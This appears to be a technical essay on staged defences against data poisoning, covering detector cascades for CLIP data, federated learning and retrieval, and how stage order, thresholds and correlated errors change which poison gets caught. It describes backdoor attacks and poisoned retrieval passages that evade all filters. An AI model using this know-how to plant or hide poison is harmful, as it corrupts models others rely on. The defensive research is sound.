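According to *Multi-Stage Classifier Design* (Trapeznikov, Saligrama and Castañón, 2012), most detection cascades follow a design that Paul Viola and Michael Jones introduced in 2001. A face detector must examine a huge number of small windows in each photograph, almost none of which contain a face. Each stage either dismisses a window as background or passes it on, and only the last stage can declare a face. The designer tunes every stage to miss very few faces and tolerates many false alarms, which later stages can correct.

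Suppose each of ten stages passes 99% of faces and 30% of background windows. If the stages err independently, 90% of faces and only about six in a million background windows pass all ten. The average background window goes through 1.4 stages, so the total computation is close to that of the first stage or two, which can be very simple.

The design is attractive here because poisoned examples, like faces, are rare. But a missed face is an isolated error, while a few hundred missed poisoned examples can together make an attack succeed. Different families of poison also leave different traces, so they lack the common pattern that faces share.

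Trapeznikov and colleagues study a more flexible design in which any stage can decide either way and passes on only the doubtful cases. Their example is a search for explosives that starts with an infrared imager or metal detector, continues with a slower body scanner and ends with a human inspector. When the probabilities are known, the best rule compares the expected cost of deciding now with the expected cost of passing the case on. They derive it for errors of equal cost. If a missed poison has its own cost M, a stage should clear an item rather than escalate it when

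M·P < δ

where P is the probability that the item is poisoned, given the results so far, and δ is the expected cost of escalating it, including any errors made later. If the next stage costs 100 units and never errs, and a missed poison does as much harm as 100,000 units of cost, the stage should clear only items with P below 0.1%. With 1% poison overall, those items must be ten times less likely to be poisoned than the average item. In practice M is hard to set, because the harm from one missed poison depends on how many others get through.

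Escalating the items with the most uncertain first-stage results isn't always best. Trapeznikov and colleagues simulated two stages that measured different features. Escalating the cases closest to the first stage's boundary led to many more errors than using a rule that also accounted for what the second stage could resolve. For poison detection, this suggests escalating an item only if the next detector measures something that could resolve the uncertainty.

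Some security pipelines save work on the malicious items instead. Ponte, Trizna and colleagues (2024) built *SLIFER*, a Windows malware scanner that runs its stages from fastest to slowest and stops at the first alarm. It first compares a file with about 2,700 known patterns, then applies two machine learning models to the file's contents, and finally emulates the program to see what it does. A harmless file that raises no alarm goes through every stage, including the slow emulation.

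That arrangement suits a stream that is mostly malware. In SLIFER's two test collections, about 60% of the files were malicious, and the early stages caught most of them. On a training set with 1% poison, it would save at most about 1% of the later stages' work, for the same reason that reordering saves little.

### CASCADE: clean, poisoned and ambiguous pairs

CASCADE applies early clearing to poisoned image-caption data. Chen and colleagues tested it mainly on CC3M, about 3.3 million captioned images from the web, with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned. A typical poisoned pair had an image with a trigger and a caption about the attacker's target, usually a banana.

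The first stage uses CLIP to turn each image into a vector x and its caption into a vector t. A small network taken from an image-captioning program then converts x into t̂, which represents a caption that would fit the image. The consistency score compares how well the two captions match the image:

Δ = | cos(x, t̂) − cos(x, t) |

Suppose a picture of a deer has a similarity of 0.8 with its generated caption. A real caption about a deer might have a similarity of 0.7, giving Δ = 0.1, while a caption about a banana might have a similarity of 0.2, giving Δ = 0.6. Comparing against the generated caption adjusts for images that have low similarity with every caption.

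CASCADE then fits a mixture model, which treats the scores of the whole dataset as a blend of three bell curves. For each pair, it calculates the probability that the score came from the lowest curve, where most clean pairs should be:

r(Δ) = φ₁N₁(Δ) / [φ₁N₁(Δ) + φ₂N₂(Δ) + φ₃N₃(Δ)]

Here N₁, N₂ and N₃ are the curves, with N₁ the lowest, and each φ is the share of pairs that belongs to its curve. CASCADE clears a pair if r is above 0.8. Chen and colleagues found that a higher cut-off would clear almost nothing. The 100 pairs with the highest Δ become a reference set of presumed poison, and CASCADE treats the rest as ambiguous. At this poison rate, a million pairs would include 5,000 poisoned ones, so the reference set holds only a small sample of them and the second stage has to find most of the others.

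The second stage relies on the fact that captions about the same target resemble one another. It measures how far an ambiguous caption is from the reference captions:

A = 1 − (average cosine similarity to the reference captions)

It turns this distance into a p-value by a method called conformal testing, which ranks a new case among known ones. Each reference caption gets its own value of A, measured against the other 99. Then

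p = (1 + number of reference captions whose A is at least as large) / 101

If only three reference captions are as far from the group as the new one, p = 4/101, or about 0.04. If ten are, p is about 0.11. CASCADE clears the pair only when p is at or below a chosen level ε, so it treats ambiguous pairs as poisoned. With ε = 0.05, it would clear the pair in the first case and remove it in the second.

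If an ambiguous poisoned pair and the reference pairs are random draws from the same distribution, the second stage clears the poisoned pair with probability at most ε. This guarantee doesn't limit how much poison the first stage clears. The reference pairs also aren't random draws, because CASCADE chooses the pairs with the most extreme scores, and some of those are clean. And because ε limits only the proportion of poisoned pairs cleared, an ε of 5% could still mean clearing 250 out of 5,000.

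Chen and colleagues trained models on the data that each version cleared and measured their performance on ImageNet, a standard image classification test. The table gives percentages. The averages cover nine attacks, and the last two columns show the two attacks that got past the first stage.

| Training data | Clean accuracy | Attack success, average | BadCLIP | Clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues |
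|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 59.7 | – | – | – |
| All data, poison included | 58.9 | 80.4 | 98.9 | 83.6 |
| Pairs cleared by the first stage | 30.2 | 14.0 | 89.3 | 36.7 |
| Pairs cleared by either stage | 58.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The first stage clears too few pairs to train a good model, and the second stage raises clean accuracy by recovering most of the remaining clean data.

The fall in attack success is harder to understand. In the published algorithm, the second stage can add pairs to the cleared set but can't remove them, so the BadCLIP poison that gave the attack an 89.3% success rate should still be in the final training set. The extra clean data may dilute it, though Souly and colleagues found that in language models the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share. The one-stage version may also have used different settings. Chen and colleagues write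 that the second stage filters "residual poisoned pairs", which doesn't explain what happens to poison that the first stage has already cleared.

The two stages together do somewhat better than a good single detector. To catch all the poison, CASCADE has to flag between 3.2% and 15.4% of clean pairs, depending on the attack, with an average of 5.8%. DAO, the best of the other detectors, looks for pairs in unusually sparse neighbourhoods. It averages 7.9%, though it flags fewer clean pairs than CASCADE on two of the nine attacks.

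Detection with CASCADE takes 12 minutes, while SafeCLIP, a defence that works during training, extends the whole run to more than 41 hours. Chen and colleagues don't break the 12 minutes down by stage, but early clearing probably saves very little of it, because the first stage has to run the encoders on every pair and the second only compares the vectors already computed. The first stage mainly supplies the reference set, so CASCADE is a good example of how to sort data three ways but not of how to save computing time.

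### Escalating a whole round of training

In federated learning, a server can also escalate an entire round. *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, a February 2026 workshop paper by Han, Wu and colleagues, proposes CustodianFL, a defence that runs a quick check in every round and filters clients only if the check finds something suspicious.

The quick check computes the cosine similarity of each client's model to the shared model from the previous round and to the client's own earlier model. Low similarity to the shared model suggests that the client is pulling training in an unusual direction, and low similarity to its own earlier model suggests that the client has changed its behaviour. If any similarity falls below a threshold, usually 0.5, the server runs the second check on all the clients. The server also runs the second check in the first round, when there are no earlier models to compare with.

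The second check measures the distance between each client's model and the previous shared model. It calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these distances and removes every client whose distance exceeds μ + λσ. Han and colleagues got the best results with λ = 0.5 and used that value in most tests.

With λ that low, the second check would remove many honest clients in every round without attackers. If their distances follow a bell curve, about 31% of them lie more than half a standard deviation above the mean and would be removed. The main benefit of the first check is to prevent this.

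Han and colleagues timed the zero-knowledge proofs, which let clients verify that the server ran the checks correctly without seeing one another's models. They didn't measure how much time their design saves in attack-free rounds.

| Model | Proof for the first check | Proof for the second check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 12 s | 21 s | 33 s |
| Text model | 34 s | 62 s | 96 s |
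| Larger image classifier | 37 s | 63 s | 100 s |

If the server could skip the second proof in rounds without an attack, it would save just under two thirds of the proof time in those rounds. With attacks in 40 of 100 rounds and a first check that never errs, proofs for the small image classifier would take an average of 12 + 0.4 × 21 = 20.4 seconds per round instead of 33.

Skipping the second check itself saves almost no time. Both checks normally use a single layer, which in the small classifier has 7,936 of the model's 1.2 million parameters. The second check probably takes no longer than the first, because it compares that layer with one reference instead of two. Skipping the second stage would save much more time if that stage were slow. If a first check as fast as FoolsGold triggered MESAS in one round out of ten, detection would average about 2.6 seconds per round, compared with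 about 24 if MESAS ran every time.

The first check's accuracy matters more than its speed. In an earlier version of the paper, Han, Buyukates and colleagues (2023) define the check's success rate as the share of rounds in which it correctly decides whether an attack is under way. With ten clients, four of them malicious, and a threshold of 0.5, the rate was at least 93% for every attack tested. But this figure combines false alarms, which waste a little time and discard some honest updates, with missed attacks, which let in every malicious client. Model replacement, one of the attacks tested, is designed to overwrite the shared model with a poisoned one, so missing it in even one round could be serious.

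The number of clients also matters, because one suspicious client is enough to trigger the second check. Suppose each honest client has a 1% chance of falling below the threshold in a given round, independently of the others. With ten clients, about 10% of rounds without an attack would trigger the second check. With 100 clients, 63% would, and most of the benefit of skipping the check would be lost. A server with many clients would need a lower threshold, which would also make attacks easier to miss.

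### Calling a language model only when needed

The layers of TRIS, a three-layer filter for retrieved documents, differ widely in running time. The clustering layer and the structural filter together take about 12 milliseconds per question. The third layer uses a language model to answer the question from memory, summarise the claims in each document, and discard documents that strongly contradict that answer. This takes seconds because the model has to judge the documents one by one.

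Munir and colleagues tested combinations of layers on 100 questions with two kinds of planted document. One kind opens by repeating the user's question so that the retriever ranks it highly, and the other opens with text the attacker optimised against the retriever.

| Layers in use | Attack success, repeated question | Attack success, optimised text | Added time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | about 74% | 0 |
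| 1 and 2 | 3% | 53% | 12 ms |
| 1 and 3 | 11% | 28% | 2.3 s |
| All three | 9% | 28% | 15.2 s |

The third layer helps against optimised text but makes the defence slightly worse against the simpler attack. Munir and colleagues attribute this to the language model discarding genuine documents with unexpected wording. On one set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, adding the layer raised the simpler attack's success rate from 12% to 31%. Calling the layer less often could improve some answers as well as save time.

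They recommend running the third layer only when the first two disagree, which happened on 21% of the questions in that harder set. The third layer adds 16 to 19 seconds each time it runs, so this would reduce the average added delay to between 3.4 and 4.0 seconds per question.

It's unclear how well this mode protects the system. Munir and colleagues give figures of 3% attack success and 12 milliseconds for it, but these are for the first two layers alone, and they report no separate test of calling the third layer on demand. They also don't define disagreement precisely. When attackers rephrased the question, the first layer discarded an average of 14 of the 50 retrieved documents on the harder set, while the second discarded almost none. If any difference between the two layers counted as disagreement, the third would run on nearly every question, not 21%.

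Disagreement is also a risky trigger for escalation because the first two layers can miss the same poison. Munir and colleagues describe a planted passage that imitated a genuine Wikipedia article and changed only the answer. It didn't repeat the question, and it clustered with the genuine documents, so the first two layers both accepted it. The third layer missed it too, but a system that escalated only on disagreement wouldn't have called even a better third layer. Passages like this account for most of the remaining successful attacks on the harder questions.

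### Setting the thresholds together

When a pipeline has two clearing stages, the best clearing threshold for each depends on the other's. In the following made-up example, a million items go through stages that take 1, 10 and 100 units of work per item, and the defender is willing to clear 100 poisoned items in total. The rows show three ways of dividing this allowance between the first two stages.

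| Poison cleared by stage 1 | All items cleared by stage 1 | Poison cleared by stage 2 | All items cleared by stage 2 | Left for stage 3 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500,000 | 90 | 400,000 | 100,000 | 16.0 million |
| 60 | 800,000 | 40 | 120,000 | 80,000 | 11.0 million |
| 95 | 900,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 95,000 | 11.5 million |

A strict first threshold sends too many items to stage 2. A very loose one uses up the allowance, so stage 2 can clear almost nothing and more items reach stage 3. We have to compare complete pairs of thresholds to see that the middle row is cheapest.

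He, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CascadeFilter*, solve this problem for general document filtering, such as finding all reviews that mention a billing issue. They didn't test it on poison. A small language model first reads a short extract from each document, then the full text if it was unsure, and a large model decides the cases that are still open. The small model gives each answer a confidence score, and the system accepts the answer if the score reaches that stage's threshold, λ₁ or λ₂. The total cost is

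C(λ₁, λ₂) = Σ c₁ᵢ + Σ c₂ᵢDᵢ⁽¹⁾ + Σ c₃ᵢDᵢ⁽¹⁾Dᵢ⁽²⁾

where c₁ᵢ, c₂ᵢ and c₃ᵢ are the costs of processing document i at each stage, and Dᵢ⁽¹⁾ and Dᵢ⁽²⁾ equal 1 if the document's score is below the threshold at that stage and 0 otherwise. Giving each document its own costs matters because long documents take more computation. If a document has scores of 0.85 and 0.90 and the stages cost 1, 3 and 20 units, thresholds of 0.80 and 0.85 let it stop after the first stage, at a cost of 1. Raising the first threshold to 0.90 sends it to the second stage, for a total of 4. Raising the second to 0.95 as well sends it to the large model, for a total of 24.

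CascadeFilter tries up to 32 values of λ₁ and 64 of λ₂ to find a good pair of thresholds. It saves the small model's answers, so trying another pair requires only arithmetic. The large model labels a random sample of documents, and CascadeFilter uses those labels to estimate how often each pair would accept a wrong answer. For each λ₁, the search starts with the strictest λ₂ and loosens it until the sample no longer gives enough evidence that the error rate is acceptable. CascadeFilter then picks the cheapest pair that passed.

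Across 13 filtering tasks, an average of 58% of documents stopped at the first stage, 28% at the second and 15% at the large model. Tuning the stages one at a time cost 2.65 times as much as tuning them together and was less accurate (90.6% versus 93.8%). Removing the first stage raised the cost by 88%, and removing the second raised it by 64%. He and colleagues caution that these costs are nominal and unaudited. They also assumed a price for the small model instead of measuring its running cost.

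The method is supposed to keep agreement with the large model above 90% in at least 95% of runs. It missed the 90% threshold in nine of 260 runs, but six of those nine were among the 20 runs of a single task. He et al. say they need the detailed logs before they can claim to have validated the guarantee.

A more basic problem is that a pipeline can keep its overall error rate low without catching any poison. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, a pipeline that clears everything has an error rate of only 1%, far below the 10% that CascadeFilter allowed in these tests. CascadeFilter's own results show how overall accuracy can hide poor performance on a rare class. On the task of finding dialogues that ended in a cancellation, which few did, its accuracy was 90.7%, but the average F1 score of the two classes was only 59.4%.

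A defender would instead have to limit the share of poison that the pipeline clears, and checking that limit requires poisoned examples. Suppose the defender wants 95% confidence that a fixed pair of thresholds clears no more than 5% of the poison. Even if the thresholds clear none of the poison in the sample, the sample must contain at least 59 poisoned items, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. At a poison rate of 1%, that takes a random sample of about 5,900 items. Examining them all with a detector that uses 100 units per item would take 0.59 million units, which is small next to the pipeline's 11 million. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the sample would need about 59,000 items and take 5.9 million units. In either case, the detector used to examine the sample would itself have to recognise the poison.

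## When the order of stages changes what is caught

Under some conditions, the order of the stages affects only what a pipeline costs. Suppose every detector is fixed, every threshold stays the same and the defender uses the union rule. Write Rᵢ for the set of items in the full dataset that detector i flags. An item in at least one of these sets eventually reaches a detector that flags it, and an item in none of them passes every stage. The pipeline therefore removes

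R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ

and this union is the same in any order. If detector A flags items 1, 2 and 3 and detector B flags items 3 and 4, the pipeline removes items 1 to 4 whichever runs first. Only the credit for item 3 changes.

If a language model may answer differently each time it reads a document, this argument holds only on average, because the model's chance of flagging the document is the same at every position. The order can change what is caught when a stage clears items early, when a detector compares items with one another, or when a stage learns from an earlier stage's results.

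### Conflicting verdicts under early clearing

Later stages do not check an item that an earlier stage has cleared, so the order of two fixed detectors matters for any item that one would clear and the other would remove.

Suppose a dataset contains 100 images with flipped labels and 100 images with a clean-label backdoor. A label check removes 90 of the flipped images and clears everything else, including all the backdoored images, because their labels are correct. A scanner for known triggers removes 80 of the backdoored images and clears everything else, including all the flipped images, because they have no trigger.

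| Arrangement | Flipped images caught | Backdoored images caught |
|---|---|---|
| Label check first, with clearing | 90 | 0 |
| Trigger scanner first, with clearing | 0 | 80 |
| Union rule, either order | 90 | 80 |

When the first detector can clear an image on its own, the order of the detectors only decides which attack gets through. If the defender clears an image only when both detectors accept it, they catch all 170 images in either order.

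### Breaking up a group of poisoned items

A clustering detector needs enough poisoned items to form a recognisable group, and an earlier stage can leave too few. Suppose 1,000 images are labelled "speed limit", but 100 of them are stop signs with a sticker. The detector removes a small cluster only if it contains at least 3% of the class, because smaller clusters are often unusual clean images. When the detector runs on the full class, the poisoned cluster makes up about 10% of it, and the detector removes 98 of the 100 poisoned images and no clean ones.

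If a loss check with 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate runs first, it removes 80 poisoned images and 18 clean ones. The remaining 20 poisoned images make up 2.2% of the 902 images left, so the clustering detector does not flag them. In the table, the loss check takes 1 unit of compute per image and clustering takes 20.

| Stages | Poisoned images removed | Clean images removed | Cost in units |
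|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering alone | 98 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Loss check, then clustering | 80 | 18 | 19,040 |
| Clustering, then loss check | 98 to 100 | 18 | 20,902 |

Ordering the detectors by c/(1 − p), lowest first, puts the loss check (about 10) before clustering (about 204). This order takes 9% less compute than the reverse but leaves 20 poisoned images in the data instead of at most two. It also catches fewer poisoned images than clustering alone, which could not happen if both detectors were fixed.

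A weaker loss check would do less harm. If it caught only half the poisoned images, the remaining 50 would make up 5.4% of the class, and clustering could still find nearly all of them. Improving an early stage can therefore make the whole pipeline worse.

One solution is to run every detector on the full dataset and delete the flagged items only at the end. Each Rᵢ is then a fixed set again, so the order no longer matters. When poison is rare, this takes little more compute than the most efficient order.

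### Exposing a quiet attack

Removing items early can also help a later stage. Suppose a detector flags every item whose score is more than three standard deviations above the average. A dataset of 1,000 items contains 980 clean ones, whose scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Ten items from a loud attack each score 50, and ten from a quiet attack each score 5.

On the full dataset, the loud attack raises the standard deviation to 5.1 and the cut-off to 15.8, so the detector misses the quiet attack, an effect statisticians call masking. If a fixed filter removes the ten loud items first, the standard deviation falls to 1.1 and the cut-off to 3.4, and the detector flags all ten quiet items. If the detector runs first, it removes only the loud items, the filter finds nothing more, and the quiet items remain in the dataset.

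Deleting everything at the end would not solve this problem, because the loud items would still be present when the detector runs. Rerunning the detector after each deletion would solve it, and MESAS removes several kinds of poison this way. But rerunning the detector can't restore a cluster that an earlier stage has broken up. To guard against both problems, a defender can run a dataset-level detector on the full dataset and again after the other stages, and remove whatever either run flags. This roughly doubles the computation the detector needs and may add false alarms.

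### TraceGuard on several attacks at once

Li and colleagues tested how TraceGuard performs when a dataset contains several attacks. Each of their three mixtures contained 100,000 image-caption pairs, 600 of them poisoned, and TraceGuard removed 5% of each mixture. The table compares its recall on these mixtures with its recall on each attack alone.

| Dataset | Patch Backdoor | BadCLIP++ | BadCLIP | ToxicTextCLIP |
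|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attack at a time | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 91.3% |
| Two attacks, equal shares | 4.67% | 100% | – | – |
| Four attacks, equal shares | at least 90% | 0.67% | at least 90% | at least 90% |
| Four attacks, unequal shares | at least 90% | 0% | at least 90% | at least 90% |

TraceGuard forms several candidate groups of suspicious examples but removes only one group. It doesn't merge them because merging groups with different patterns may add unrelated clean examples. In the two-attack mixture, it removed all 300 BadCLIP++ examples but only 14 of the 300 Patch Backdoor examples. One group can cover several attacks, as in the four-attack mixtures, but it isn't guaranteed to cover all of them.

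These results suggest that removing some attacks can make some of the remaining ones easier to detect and others harder. BadCLIP++ went almost undetected alongside three other attacks, but TraceGuard caught all of it when BadCLIP and ToxicTextCLIP were absent. Recall on Patch Backdoor, however, fell from at least 90% to under 5%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removal, because the number of examples per attack also rose, from 150 in the equal four-attack mixture to 300 in the two-attack one.

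Overall recall hides these failures. It rose from 70.2% in the equal four-attack mixture to 85.5% in the unequal one, largely because the unequal mixture had fewer examples of the attack that TraceGuard missed.

A second detector, the CLIPScore filter, might fill the gap. On single attacks, it caught 97% of the Patch Backdoor poison and 26% of the BadCLIP++ poison. If TraceGuard ran first on the two-attack mixture, it would catch all of BadCLIP++, and CLIPScore with a fixed cut-off should then catch most of Patch Backdoor. If CLIPScore ran first, the poisoned examples left in the dataset would be about 220 from BadCLIP++ and perhaps ten from Patch Backdoor, and TraceGuard's recall on that mixture is unknown.

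Running TraceGuard before CLIPScore is therefore safer, and it takes little extra time. The measured parts of TraceGuard take between 29 and 54 minutes on about 100,000 examples, so removing 5% of them with CLIPScore first would save about three minutes at most. Li and colleagues don't report testing this pair.

### Changing the poison rate

An early stage also changes the poison rate in the data that later stages receive. Li and colleagues varied this rate for four attacks. When BadCLIP++ poison made up 20% of the data, TraceGuard found all of it, and removing it lowered the attack's success rate from 99.2% to 4.0%. At all four nonzero rates they tested below 5%, TraceGuard removed 10% of each dataset but none of the poison. An early stage that removed most of the BadCLIP++ poison could therefore cause TraceGuard to miss the rest.

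However, a low poisoning rate alone can't explain these misses. In the main comparison, TraceGuard caught all the BadCLIP++ poison even though only about 0.3% of that dataset was poisoned, as implied by the reported recall, false positive rate and share removed. The rate experiment used newly sampled sets of clean and poisoned examples, so the mix of examples probably matters too.

More poison can also make detection worse. For the Concept-Guided Backdoor, TraceGuard's recall was 100% at a poison rate of 10% but only 3.4% at 20%, where the attack still succeeded 90% of the time after filtering. Ranking the examples and removing the top 20% instead cut the success rate to 0.01%, so the ranking was good enough and the failure came from how TraceGuard chose the group to remove. If an earlier stage removed half of this poison at random, the poison rate would fall from 20% to about 11%, where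 TraceGuard might do much better.

High recall can also mean losing a lot of clean data. With 25% TokenSwap poison, TraceGuard caught every poisoned example but removed half the dataset, including a third of the clean examples. Filtering before TraceGuard could help or harm it, so a defender would have to test the combination.

### Learning from an earlier stage's mistakes

CASCADE's second stage can't run first because it uses 100 reference pairs that the first stage selects. It clears a pair only if the pair's caption is unlike the reference captions. A wrong reference set can therefore make CASCADE discard clean data or clear poison.

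Suppose two captions about the same target have a similarity of 0.8, and any other two captions have a similarity of 0.3. If all 100 reference captions are about the attacker's target, bananas, each is 0.2 away from the others. A clean caption is 0.7 away from the reference captions, farther than any of them is from the rest. Its p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01, so CASCADE clears it at ε = 0.05.

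Now suppose 30 of the 100 reference captions are clean. These are also at a distance of 0.7, so the p-value of a new clean caption rises to 31/101, or about 0.31, and CASCADE treats the pair as poisoned. Even five clean reference captions would raise the p-value to 0.06, just above the limit. Real captions vary more, so the change would be more gradual. Banana captions still get high p-values, so this mistake removes clean data without letting poison through.

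Chen and colleagues found that CASCADE identified all the poison with reference sets of 50 to 400 pairs. Larger sets included more clean pairs and gradually made detection worse.

An extra filter before CASCADE could contaminate even a small reference set with clean pairs. A dataset of 100,000 pairs with 0.5% poison contains 500 poisoned pairs. If a CLIPScore filter removes 95% of them first, only 25 are left, so at least 75 of the 100 reference pairs must be clean. CASCADE would then treat most of the ambiguous clean pairs as poisoned. Running CASCADE on the full dataset avoids this.

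CASCADE clears poison when the reference set contains no examples from one of the attacks. If all the reference captions are about bananas, captions from a second attack about volcanoes are as far from the reference set as clean captions are. Both get a p-value of about 0.01, so the second stage clears the volcano captions too.

Chen and colleagues tested datasets with two or three targets. In every case, CASCADE had at least a 0.98 probability of rating a random poisoned pair as more suspicious than a random clean one. The simplified numbers fit this result. If half the reference captions are about each target, their distance from the rest is about 0.45, still well below 0.7. But each dataset contained only one type of attack, so the first stage could probably find all the targets in a dataset about equally well. A harder test would combine an obvious attack with BadCLIP, which the first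 stage often misses, and give the two attacks different targets.

### Experiments on other combinations of defences

Two studies looked at how machine learning defences interact more generally, but most of their combinations are not pairs of poisoning detectors. Many, for example, combine protection against altered inputs with privacy protection or proof of ownership.

In *Landseer*, Sharma, Agbozo and colleagues (2026) present a framework that automatically runs many combinations of defences. They surveyed 35 defences, integrated 11 and generated more than 700 combinations, using a small image classifier and CIFAR-10.

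Their clearest result about order involves an outlier filter and a watermark, both applied before training. The watermark is a backdoor that the model's owner adds by stamping a trigger on 10% of the training images. The owner can later prove ownership by showing that the model responds to the trigger. When these were the only two defences, their order made no difference. Order did matter when the pipeline also included adversarial training, which trains the model on deliberately altered inputs, or pruning, which removes suspicious parts of the trained network. In those pipelines, filtering before watermarking improved watermark detection by more than 5%, though with pruning the outlier filter's score fell by 2% to 5%.

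This is probably because a filter applied after the watermark deletes some of the stamped images. The weakened watermark may survive ordinary training but not a further defence. Removing a real backdoor this way would be a success. The result also suggests that testing detectors in pairs can miss order effects that appear only when a third stage is added.

The timing of a defence also seemed to matter. Filtering outliers before training worked well with adversarial training, and both defences' scores improved by more than 5%. Pruning the network after training conflicted with adversarial training. But filtering and pruning are different techniques, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

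Testing every combination of defences takes a lot of computation, so *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) proposes Def\Con, a set of rules for predicting conflicts. If two defences act at the same point (before, during or after training), Def\Con predicts a conflict when the later one changes the whole model or every training record, because this may undo the earlier one's effect. If they act at different points, it predicts a conflict when the earlier defence relies on a weakness that the later one removes. For example, adversarial training suppresses the backdoor that a watermark needs.

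The order matters in Def\Con. A defence that changes every record can come before one that changes only a few, but not after it. For larger combinations, Def\Con checks the possible orders at each point and rejects those in which two neighbouring defences conflict.

Duddu and colleagues compared Def\Con with a simpler rule that allows two defences only if they act at different points. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on combinations that work and the accuracy on those that don't. On eight combinations from earlier research, Def\Con scored 90% and the simpler rule 40%. On 30 new combinations, the scores were 86% and 36%. The second test is more informative because the team had used earlier research to refine the rules.

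We can learn little about poisoning detectors from these scores. Duddu and colleagues left out filters that clean the training data because earlier work had found that they were not robust. They also left out their only pair of poisoning defences because both had the same purpose. If applied to detectors, the rules would probably treat deleting flagged items as a change to only a few records and predict no conflict in either order. They would therefore miss the problem in the stop-sign example, where the loss check leaves too few poisoned images for clustering to find.

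Neither study, nor the TraceGuard and CASCADE papers, reports an experiment that runs the same poisoning detectors in different orders and measures both recall and compute. With two detectors, such an experiment would need to test both orders and also run each detector alone on the full dataset, to show how much the first detector's deletions help or harm the second. It would also have to report recall separately for each attack, because overall recall can rise while one attack goes undetected.

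Defenders can run this test by planting known poison in a sample of their own data, and they may not need to try every order. Under the union rule, three fixed detectors and one dataset-level detector have 24 possible orders but at most eight different results, because the dataset-level detector's verdicts depend only on which of the eight possible subsets of the other three has already run.

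## How false alarms and missed poisons add up

Every stage added under the union rule can catch more poison, but it also removes more clean data. A designer can estimate both effects from each detector's recall and false positive rate.

### Combining the error rates

Suppose a pipeline has n fixed detectors that make their mistakes independently. Detector i has a false positive rate fᵢ and, for a given attack family, a recall rᵢ. A clean item stays in the dataset only if every detector passes it, so the share of clean data that the pipeline removes is

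clean loss = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)⋯(1 − fₙ)

A poisoned item gets through only if every detector misses it, so for each attack family

recall = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)⋯(1 − rₙ)

Suppose a pipeline has three specialist detectors, each of which flags 95% of the poison from its own family, 5% of the poison from each of the other two families, and 5% of clean items. Recall is 1 − 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 95.5% for every family, and clean loss is 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%. The pipeline covers three families instead of one but loses nearly three times as much clean data as a single detector. The extra half point of recall is no better than random deletion would give, because each detector flags poison from other families at the same rate as clean items.

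In a dataset of 10,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, this pipeline would remove about 95 poisoned examples and 1,412 clean ones. With ten such specialist detectors, it would remove 40% of the clean data.

Published error rates give similar results. *RPP* (2026) reports recall and false positive rates for activation clustering and for ASSET, a detector that uses optimisation to separate poisoned from clean data. The last column of the table is calculated from these figures using the formulas. Each cell gives recall, then the false positive rate, in percent.

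| Attack | Activation clustering | ASSET | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.8 / 2.8 | 89.9 / 17.8 | 99.8 / 20.1 |
| Narcissus | 9.3 / 26.7 | 92.1 / 4.3 | 92.8 / 29.9 |

A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect needs both detectors. But against either attack, the less suitable detector adds at most two percentage points of recall and removes at least another 17% of the clean data.

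### When detectors make the same mistakes

If the detectors' false positives are not independent, the share of clean data lost can range from the largest single false positive rate to the sum of all the rates. For the three specialists, that range is 5% to 15%. Assuming independence gives 14.3%, which is close to the worst case.

Medical researchers combine diagnostic tests in the same way and add a term for overlap. In the form used by *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, the formulas for two detectors become

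poison missed = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) + C₁

clean data kept = (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) + C₂

where C₁ is the covariance of the two detectors' results on poisoned items and C₂ is their covariance on clean ones. Suppose both detectors have 80% recall on the same attack and a 5% false positive rate. If they are independent, recall is 96% and clean loss is 9.8%. With a correlation of 0.5 on both kinds of item, C₁ is 0.08 and C₂ is 0.024, so recall falls to 88% and clean loss to 7.4%. The best partners raise the same false alarms but miss different poison.

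Detectors that examine the same signal may fail together. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) ran both methods on the activations of one network. When 5% of CIFAR-10 carried a backdoor, activation clustering caught 96% of the poison. At 10%, it caught none, and spectral signatures ranked a random poisoned image above a random clean one 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The attack succeeded 97% of the time.

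The attacker had moved 5,000 images into a class that already held 5,000, so poison made up half the class. Tamang's clustering detector flags a cluster only if it contains at most 35% of its class, so a cluster holding all the poison was too large to flag. Spectral signatures probably failed because the clean and poisoned groups were the same size, which put the class average midway between them and left both about equally far from it.

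### Dividing a false-alarm budget

Since clean loss can't exceed the sum of the false positive rates, a designer can set a limit F on clean loss and divide it among the stages. With F = 5% and three stages, equal shares are 1.67% each, and the limit holds however the detectors overlap. Assuming independence raises each share only slightly, to 1 − (1 − F)^(1/3) = 1.70%.

Splitting the false positive budget equally among detectors is often wasteful. Suppose detector A needs a false positive rate of 0.5% to reach 90% recall on its attack family, B needs 1.5% and C needs 3%. These rates add up to the 5% budget, but equal shares of about 1.7% would give A more than it needs and leave C below 90% recall.

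The designer can set each threshold by running the detector on trusted clean data and choosing the score that only the permitted share of that data exceeds. This works only if the trusted data resembles the data to be screened. For a dataset-level detector, the designer also has to measure the false-alarm rate on the data that remains after earlier stages.

### False alarms in practice

Defenders usually don't know whether a dataset contains any poison, so pipelines often screen entirely clean data. Li and colleagues ran TraceGuard on three poison-free datasets and on an equal mixture of examples from four sources. It removed between 5% and 10% of each single-source dataset and 20% of the mixture. Mixing had the largest effect on examples from CC3M, the web-image collection. TraceGuard removed 5% of them when it screened CC3M alone but 41% in the mixture. A designer who set the false-alarm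 budget using CC3M alone would have underestimated the loss of CC3M examples in the mixture by a factor of eight.

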